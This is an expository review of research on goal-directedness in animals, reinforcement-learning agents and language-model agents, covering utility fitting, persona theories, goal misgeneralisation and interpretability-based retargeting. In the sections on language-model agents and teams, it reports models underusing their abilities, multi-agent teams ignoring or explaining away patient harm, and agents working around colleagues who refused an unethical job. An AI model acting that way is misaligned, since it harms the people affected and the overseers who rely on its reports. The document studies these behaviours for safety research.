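The measure compares a goal only with random choice. A thermostat that always switches its heater the right way scores a full bit per decision, although a simple rule ("if it's cold, heat") predicts it just as well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the goal with a mechanical rule instead. They describe a device by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by the utility function it approximately maximises. An observer who starts out thinking that both are equally likely can apply Bayes' rule:

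P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices choose each move based on the previous move and what is directly in front of them, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules even without noise. The possible agents try to reach one of the balloons, with various error rates. The table gives the surprise of each path, in nats, under the two hypotheses. The hypothesis with the lower number fits the path better.

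| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The path straight to a balloon favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. Even the clumsy path of 66 steps favours an agent, because a mechanical rule would be unlikely to reach such an awkward place. For the random path, the method gives a probability of 92% that the triangle is a device. But guessing each move at random would give a surprise of only 138.6 nats, so neither hypothesis explains the path well, and the method cannot show this.

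The result can also depend on which kinds of agent the observer considers. One path headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The path's surprise was 64.5 nats assuming a device produced it, 92.1 assuming an agent with a single goal, and 30.3 assuming an agent that can change goals. An observer who hadn't considered agents that change goals would have been sure that it was a device.

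A third problem arises if the observer allows every possible program as a device. One such program contains a planner and a goal, so the system's description as a device is never much longer than its description as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that take a long time to compute, as one containing a planner would.

Their approach fits Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing to a system when it shortens the system's description. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo includes a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a huge list of weights, while describing it by its goal takes only "it wants to win at Go". A thermostat is a borderline case, because its two descriptions are about equally simple. Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock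 in the pipe as an agent.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as correct beliefs would, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. Beliefs and goals often can't be told apart from behaviour alone. A mouse that goes left may want cheese and expect it on the left, or want to avoid cheese and expect it on the right. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) therefore describes systems as having states that combine features of beliefs and desires.

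### In the eye of the beholder

Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from a system's behaviour or internals.

One of MacDermott and colleagues' cases is a mouse that searches for cheese in a grid that has none. Every path is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering, and their measure gives zero. This is the old problem of the prospector who digs for gold where there isn't any. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a score of zero means a lack of evidence, which the experimenter can fix by adding cheese.

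Rajcic and Søgaard's question about exactly what the mouse wants is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. An experimenter can tell any two of these goals apart with the right test, such as offering bread, but there are always more candidates. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must be a perfect maximiser whose goal carries over to every new environment, and the experimenter must see everything and design the environments.

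Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the second mouse's best response depends on which. Modelling each mouse's beliefs about the other soon requires too much computation. Simplifying assumptions, such as both mice playing equilibrium strategies, make the problem manageable but may be false.

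It is also hard to measure goal-directedness by looking inside a system. Different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, and a mouse may reach cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) trains a classifier to recognise goal-directed networks from their activations. To show how hard it is to read goals from internals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

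Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that networks don't directly encode goals is too strong. A network's weights determine how it responds to every input, so they contain whatever distinguishes a network trained on one task from one trained on the other. Running each network on examples of both tasks might well have revealed which task it had learned. The experiment does suggest that a classifier can't easily recognise a goal across many separately trained networks. Reading plans from a single network's activations, as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban, is easier.

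### Relative to a description

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, also think that agency is relative, but they see this as a starting point for a science of agency. Before measuring agency, an observer has to decide where the system ends, which variables could cause its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a person's stick could count as part of the person or part of the environment. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having that as its goal, unless the observer has a principle for excluding such goals.

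*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of the system. It proposes a criterion based on how a system processes information. But something can be relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion. A car's speed is 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road and zero relative to its driver, and everyone who chooses the road as the frame gets the same answer. Likewise, anyone who chooses the same actions, outcome and trials will agree that the 90% mouse scores 0.53 bits. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly replies that such a measure makes the interpretation explicit.

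A score of this kind can also support testable predictions. For example, an observer can fit a utility function to half of the trials and use it to predict the rest. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, but leave open which principles for choosing are defensible. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. For safety, they would rather watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents.

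### Whether agency is a natural kind

SJ Beard argued in a 2026 LessWrong post that agency is a useful construct and not a natural kind (a category that reflects how the world is and not just our interests). When we ask whether a system is an agent, we really want to know other things, such as how it processes information and makes decisions. Beard compares this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is only a convenient summary of other facts. The summary works well for people but may mislead us about AI systems.

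Beard worries most that people who treat agency as a natural kind tend to assume that real agents maximise utility, and then dismiss the untidy behaviour of actual humans and machines as imperfect agency. The assumption could also come true, because descriptions of AI systems as ruthless maximisers can end up in the training data and shape the systems. By contrast, Beard recalls, when the physicist Leo Szilard advised workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them, the advice made them more careful without affecting the uranium.

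One reader replied that this is an argument against a theory of rationality, and that a concept can be as natural as other concepts in biology without implying a utility function. Another argued that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a natural concept for anything that can sense and move. Beard partly agreed but expects the resulting goal-directedness to remain imperfect.

Beard lists temperature among the useful constructs, along with money and weeds, but it is also the standard example of a natural latent. Some simple goals meet the same conditions. Suppose half the mice in a laboratory go towards cheese 90% of the time and the other half go away from it 90% of the time. These mice are statistically equivalent to the two bent coins, so a mouse's kind is very nearly an exact natural latent over two batches of ten trials. Any observer who predicts the batches correctly, and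 whose latent explains why they are alike, therefore has information that almost completely determines the mouse's kind.

The concept these observers share depends on the choice of trials, but not on whether anyone likes to describe behaviour in terms of goals. It covers only a tendency to move towards cheese or away from it. Whether "wants cheese" is a better description than "turns towards the smell" depends on what the mouse does in other situations, such as when the only route to the cheese first leads away from it.

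## Language model agents: whether they have goals

An experimenter has to infer what a mouse wants from its behaviour, but can tell a language model its goal in a sentence. A language model agent writes commands, a program carries them out, and the agent reads the results. We can ask how fully such an agent works towards the goal in its instructions, and whether it has goals that nobody gave it.

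### Using abilities towards a given goal

An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their score compares the model's actual result R with the result of acting at random and with the result it would get by using its abilities fully:

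GD = (R − R_random) / (R_full − R_random).

In Everitt and colleagues' simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement is typically off by about 10%, so it helps to measure every block several times. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers gave it the separate task of estimating one block's height, then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. With four blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the tallest two averages 17 cm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulated towers average 16.8 cm but the model's actual towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is the actual improvement over random choice divided by the simulated improvement, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

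The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores, but most models fell short. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. When told to "really go for it", Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers, but still not as good as its abilities allowed.

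The models ranked in roughly the same order on harder tasks, such as building two towers of equal height while a fifth of the agent's actions went wrong at random. They also ranked similarly in how persistently they rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait, though every task involved blocks. The method assumes that models make a full effort on the short tasks, and it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may take few measurements because of that competing goal. The models tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

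### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied an agent's behaviour and internals in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to walk to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, and it could see the whole grid as text. Mirroring the grid, rotating it, or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly affect its performance, so it wasn't relying on a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

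The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text. Someone who had watched only the runs with a door could not have told whether the model fetched the key only to open the door or was also drawn to keys.

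They trained probes to identify what was on each square from the model's activations. Before the model started to reason about its move, a small neural network used as a probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. This imprecise map might explain some of the agent's mistakes, since a wrong move could be right for where the model represents the goal. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. The figure was 37% in full mazes and 88% in nearly open grids. Some of these matches would occur by chance. Even if the decoded map were unrelated to the agent's choices, about a quarter of mistakes in a maze would be optimal on it, because usually one of the four moves is right, and up to half in an open grid, where usually two are.

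If the agent were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the true grid, but 83% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map and 87% on the true grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to reducing each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the true grid did, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

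After the model had reasoned, the probes read the map less accurately (60%, down from 75%) and the next move more accurately (66%, up from 42%). This fits the idea that reasoning turns a rough picture of the grid into a decision. But when the researchers altered the activations, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They therefore haven't established that the agent uses the information the probes read, whereas Bush and colleagues did establish this for the network that plays Sokoban.

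### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had put in a prompt. They made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, and then fitted a utility to each outcome that varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The fitted probability that a model chooses x over y is

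P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one that cost the trader money. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight ways to choose between the three pairs are cycles. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

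Larger models' rankings were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues think is due to overlapping training data. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* reports a similar result for GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which leaned towards and away from the same tasks among the twelve tested, though sometimes to very different degrees.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated a test that asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose the neutral answer every time once they added one. They also gave opinion surveys to five models. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries.

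The original ranking still has some meaning despite the neutral answers. If GPT-4o had no leaning, it would choose at random when forced to choose, and random choices don't produce a consistent ranking. But most real decisions allow an agent to treat people equally or do nothing, so a leaning that disappears when a neutral option is available is weak evidence about what the model would do.

A more recent study, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), challenges the idea that a single ranking lies behind a model's choices. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking plus random noise, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The study found that seven open-weight models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions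 stayed fixed.

They explain this as a mixture of several consistent rankings within each model. If a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each, it will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Mixtures like this often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's took only one. Chawla and colleagues interpret such mixtures as several systems of value within one model. However, DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about which isotopes have longer half-lives, a question with a correct answer, also took about four rankings, so patchy knowledge can produce the same pattern as conflicting values.

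### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model's ranking of outcomes reflects goals, it should affect more than the model's answers to questions about outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of new choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations as competition entries. In the main experiment, the prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Three AI judges compared the texts without seeing the prompts.

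| First prompt compared with second prompt | How often the first produced the better text |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome compared with low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort compared with no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome compared with no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could have done better, since they wrote better texts when asked to try harder. They also responded to stated consequences, since they did worse when winning would fund something harmful. Yet the prospect of an outcome they had ranked high did not detectably improve their writing. A conscientious translator may prefer one sponsor and still do equally good work for another, so the experiment doesn't rule out preferences that affect other kinds of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream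 Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

### The model, the character or a figure of speech

To build an AI assistant, developers first train a model to predict text of every kind (pre-training), then adjust it to reply as a helpful assistant (post-training). People disagree about where in the resulting system any goals would be.

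One position is that goals belong to the trained model itself, much as Hubinger and colleagues imagined an optimiser forming inside a network. The extreme version compares the model to a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing the friendly assistant as a mask. On this view, the same goal should persist whichever character the model plays. In a situation very unlike training, the model might stop acting as the assistant and pursue that goal openly.

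*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defends a second position, that goals belong mainly to a character the model plays. Pre-training teaches the model to simulate many characters, because predicting a story requires understanding what the people in it want. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, the way to predict what an AI system will do in a new situation is to ask what the Assistant would do.

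The character view explains why a model trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for may express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is the same. A programmer who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, while one who writes them on request is just following instructions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that many roles may be too fleeting to count as characters in this sense, but describes the assistant and the "evil" character that emerges after such training as recurring profiles with mechanisms of their own.

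The third position is that talk of goals is only a useful shorthand. Chawla and colleagues, for example, say that models choose as if they had rankings, but make no claim about what happens inside the models. On this view, an ascribed goal should predict behavior in situations similar to those that provided the evidence for it, but there is no reason to trust it elsewhere. This is consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappeared when they added a neutral answer.

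Text that a model writes outside ordinary conversations helps to test the first two positions. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, and it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. This counts somewhat against the shoggoth view, since we might expect a model with a strong goal of its own to pursue it there too.

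Another of their experiments is harder for a strict version of the character view to explain. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide what the Assistant must do. If it lands heads, the Assistant must solve a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose, and if it lands tails, the Assistant must plan to poison a city's water supply, which the model tends to avoid. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, its base model, before post-training, typically gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The character view could still hold if post-training taught the model to expect stories in which events turn out as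 the Assistant prefers, but then the character's traits would not explain all of the model's behavior.

Marks and colleagues also consider an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism selects characters to serve a trained objective. For example, a model trained to keep users talking might switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging, even if none of those characters has that goal. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter, and they expect that much heavier post-training could produce goals that belong to no character.

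Experiments on role play suggest that predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing both its character and the underlying model. *ANIMASK* (2026) compares what models do in a role with what they do by default, at 2,824 decision points per model. At about 75% of these points, the model's default action already fitted the role. When a role called for crossing a line, five models did so 79% to 87% of the time, but a GPT model did so only 64% of the time. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports that a sceptical character and a warm one, both built on the same model, gave the same core advice and differed mainly in what they added to it. The sceptical character also offered to drop its role if the user's problem was real. An engineer who knows only an agent's role may therefore mispredict its behaviour when the role conflicts with the model's defaults.

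### Teams of agents

The mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues describe works like a vote. If three agents hold the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a group can lack a consistent goal even though every member has one. This example doesn't show whether a group can also pursue an end that none of its members pursues.

In one sense, a group of language models can clearly have a goal that no single model in it has. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Jones and colleagues that someone with bad intentions can combine two individually safe models to complete a harmful task that neither does reliably alone. In that case, though, the goal belongs to the person who divides up the work.

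Groups of cooperating agents are a better test. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built AI consultancies whose managers, specialists and interns exchange emails and write a proposal for a client. They based ten requests on real enforcement cases. In one, the client wants a regional bank to make more profit, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. Two further tasks involved writing software. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business goals than the same model working alone, but 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. The ethics gap was 2.27 points after excluding cases in which an agent or organisation refused the job. An AI grader gave these scores, but people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found a gap.

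Some organisations also showed a kind of persistence, one of the traditional signs of a goal. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. However, people had given the group the aim of finishing the proposal, and the remaining agents shared that aim.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied such teams more closely in a paper published in November 2026, using five Anthropic models. In one task, a project manager and eight programmers write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program has to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of whom have sepsis, so the program has to catch at least 27. Treating only those 27 already costs $1,445 per patient on average, so every team has to miss at least one target.

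With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did, missing about 16 more patients. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. How a model behaves alone or in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

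No agent had instructions to put money before patients. The transcripts suggest that nobody looked after the safety target because each programmer stayed within the assigned part of the work. This explanation is simpler than saying that the team developed a goal of saving money. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the complete program, and more likely to ignore or explain away any harm they found. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably fix this. Teams went back to behaving like a single agent when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and one programmer was responsible for overall safety, with permission to change any file.

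If the team had been pursuing low costs as a goal in itself, the other agents might have worked around the safety lead, as the consultants worked around colleagues who refused. The remedy worked, which suggests that the original teams had dropped a goal rather than acquired a new one. To show that a group has a goal of its own, an experimenter would have to leave that goal out of every member's instructions, block one way of reaching it, and see whether the group finds another.

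## Giving an AI a goal through its own concepts

The hospital teams in the sepsis task had a target of catching 95% of cases, which anyone could check by counting. Most of what people care about is harder to measure. A doctor wants patients to be well, but wellbeing is a latent variable that the doctor infers from test results, complaints and facial expressions. An AI system can have the same goal only if something in its own model corresponds to wellbeing. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model. He considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

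### Goals that refer to things nobody sees

Having an AI system learn from people's judgements may not avoid the problem, because people can judge only what they are shown. Wentworth imagines a system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, there is a genocide in a remote country. If no picture shows it, the person will rank that world as highly as one without the genocide. If the pictures of some worlds include news reports of mass graves, the person will rank those worlds low, and the system may learn that killings are acceptable as long as they stay out of the news.

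Asking people to rank the system's actions instead doesn't solve this problem. People can't foresee every consequence of an action, and their models of the world may be wrong or lack the concepts to describe it, as premodern people had no concept of genetic engineering. Observing people's behaviour isn't enough either, because someone may care about the happiness of strangers their choices will never affect, and those choices can't show how much they care.

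Some things people value may not exist. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. A machine that adopts this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but in a more accurate model the goal may not refer to anything.

A machine can run into the same difficulty when its own model improves. Suppose programmers tell a machine to make as much diamond as possible. Its model of physics consists of indivisible atoms of different elements, so they write code that counts the carbon atoms in the model that are bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine later discovers protons, neutrons and electrons, and rebuilds its model from them. Nothing in the new model has the label "carbon", so the count is zero whatever the machine does. If the programmers repair the code by counting nuclei with six protons and six neutrons, the machine will ignore carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and also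 forms diamond. People find the right repair easily because they know what they meant by "diamond", but the machine has only the old code.

Natural latents offer some help here. Suppose "diamond" is a natural latent over things that both theories predict correctly, such as the hardness of two pieces of the same stone. Then a new model that explains why the pieces are alike still determines whether the stone is diamond. However, the theorem doesn't supply the function for working this out.

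### Running past the coin

Programmers usually don't write a goal in terms of a machine's model. They reward the behaviour they want and hope the machine learns the goal behind it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

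When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but the goal it appears to pursue is not the one they rewarded.

"Get the coin", "reach the end wall" and "go right" all earned the same reward in training. To separate the last two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. It walked through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "go right" fits best. The agent also had a component called a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. The agent had therefore learned two different substitutes for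 the coin, and an engineer who inferred its goal from the critic would have been wrong.

In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. This resembles GPT-OSS-20B's detours to pick up keys that opened nothing. A third agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem. This is hard to call a mistake because its training didn't determine whether the goal was lines or yellow things.

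More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then went for the coin wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin after further training on levels where the coin had moved, without any reward information from those levels. These remedies all need examples where the coin and the end of the level are in different places. Such examples are easy to make in a game, but nobody can list every pair of concepts that happened to coincide in the training of a general AI system.

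### Setting the goal by hand

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a more direct method, which he calls retargeting the search. It depends on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and has three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept of what the engineers want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends".
2. Find the general-purpose search process that the system uses to make plans.
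3. Rewire the search so that it looks for ways to bring about whatever the concept describes.

Turning the dial on a heater is the simplest case of changing a system's goal, since the rest of the mechanism then works towards the new target. If engineers could do the same to a trained network, it wouldn't matter which goal training had produced, because they would replace it. They would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth expects they would usually have to compose it from the system's concepts instead of finding it ready-made. They would probably also have to repeat the procedure throughout training, so that the system never becomes capable while it has the wrong goal.

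At least four things must be true for this to work:

- The system has concepts from which engineers can compose the right target.
- Engineers can find those concepts and confirm that the system uses them.
- The system contains a search process that works for many different targets.
- The target still describes what people want when the system searches hard for ways to achieve it.

There is fairly good evidence that suitable concepts exist for ordinary objects, since separately trained networks partly match in which things they treat as alike. The evidence is weaker for values. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that a system may have a concept that corresponds to what people care about, but a very fuzzy one. A model can predict text with a rough concept of fairness that leaves disputed cases undecided. That concept may also really be "what people call fair", which differs from fairness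 wherever people are mistaken, so optimising it would bring back the problem of the hidden genocide.

Wentworth responds by choosing an easier target. He guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" is easier to express in a system's own concepts than "human values". This seems right, because a language model can't follow a loosely worded request without a usable concept of what someone is asking for. However, a system that does what a user intends could still cause harm if the user's intentions are bad.

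### Swapping one coin for another

A network can represent a concept without using it to choose actions. For example, the CoinRun agent's activations might encode the coin's position even as the agent runs past it. An engineer who read that position with a probe might wrongly conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory for checking this. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers can test for a match with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's activity on one input into its run on another.

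Suppose a network moves a character toward a coin along a row of ten squares, and researchers suspect that a group of its activations holds the coin's position. When the character is on square 5 and the coin is on square 8, the network moves the character right. The researchers then run the network with the character on square 2 and the coin on square 4, and copy the suspected activations from this run into the first one. If those activations hold the coin's position, the network should act as if the coin were on square 4 and move the character left.

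If the activations instead hold the distance to the coin, they now represent "two squares to the right", and the network should keep moving right. It should also keep moving right if it doesn't use these activations at all. Copying from a run with the character on square 9 and the coin on square 4 separates these two possibilities:

| What the activations hold | Copied from character on 2, coin on 4 | Copied from character on 9, coin on 4 |
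|---|---|---|
| The coin's position | Left | Left |
| The distance to the coin | Right | Left |
| Nothing the network uses | Right | Right |

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues also define degrees of faithfulness. Researchers can repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and count how often the algorithm predicts the result. Geiger and colleagues also show that many existing interpretability methods, including steering a model by altering its activations, fit into the same theory.

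Such a test can still mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for how many places it tested, it found some in the brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If researchers try 100 groups of activations, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about five will pass. Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing each explanation with explicit alternatives, as the table does, and reporting the result's uncertainty.

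Even a well-run test covers only the inputs the researchers tried. A group of activations that tracks the coin in ordinary levels might track any round yellow object in unusual ones.

### Whether there is a search to redirect

The comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* are mostly about whether trained systems will contain a general-purpose search. One reader thought they probably won't, because search is inefficient. No computer can compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. A system might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in how it came up with them, so changing the criterion for choosing among them may achieve little.

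Wentworth replied that good search methods use heuristics (rules of thumb about which options look promising) instead of trying every plan, and that many heuristics work for any target. In a maze, for example, a useful estimate of the remaining distance is the number of steps it would take without walls. From row 2, column 3 to row 7, column 5, that is 5 + 2 = 7 steps. If the target moves to row 2, column 9, the same rule gives 6 steps.

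Other heuristics work for only one target. If the maze solver had memorised the true distance from every square to the original target, that table would be useless for the new one. Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose heuristics and endgame tables are all designed for winning. If it were given a different goal involving pawns, it would have to relearn or recompute most of them. The reader expected specialised heuristics to speed up search so much that a retargeted system couldn't compete with systems still pursuing their original goals. Wentworth accepted that specialised systems would be faster at their own tasks, but thought the most dangerous systems would be general ones.

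His best evidence for retargetable search is that people take on new goals all the time. He listed tasks that a colleague had handled at work, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Language model agents also work towards whatever goal is in the prompt. But something in the person or the model decides which goals to take on, and an engineer would have to replace that part too. Wentworth suggested changing only the outermost search, which could still generate smaller problems to solve along the way. The first reader agreed that this could work in a system with an outermost search, but still expected search to play a small part in real systems.

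Evidence from the Sokoban-playing network partly supports both sides. Researchers can read and alter its plans, but Bush and colleagues only changed the route it took to the same goal. They did not find a place where the goal is stored.

Wentworth adds that a system without such a search may not be very dangerous anyway. That would follow if dangerous intelligence requires a general-purpose search, but nobody has shown that it does. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal quite competently, and Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation can occur without any learned search process.

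### Concepts that fail when optimised

A concept can be good enough for prediction and still be a bad target. Suppose a system can recognise diamonds almost perfectly, but one plan in a million produces a fake that it rates above any real diamond. If it considers a thousand plans, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a fake. If it considers a billion, it will find about a thousand and choose one of them, because it rates them highest. The better the system is at searching, the more likely it is to find cases where its concept is wrong.

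The theorems about natural latents don't rule this out, because their errors are averages. An uncertainty of 0.01 bits about whether something is a diamond could mean a little doubt in every case, or a full bit of doubt in one case out of a hundred. An optimiser may seek out those cases, even though a predictor would seldom meet them.

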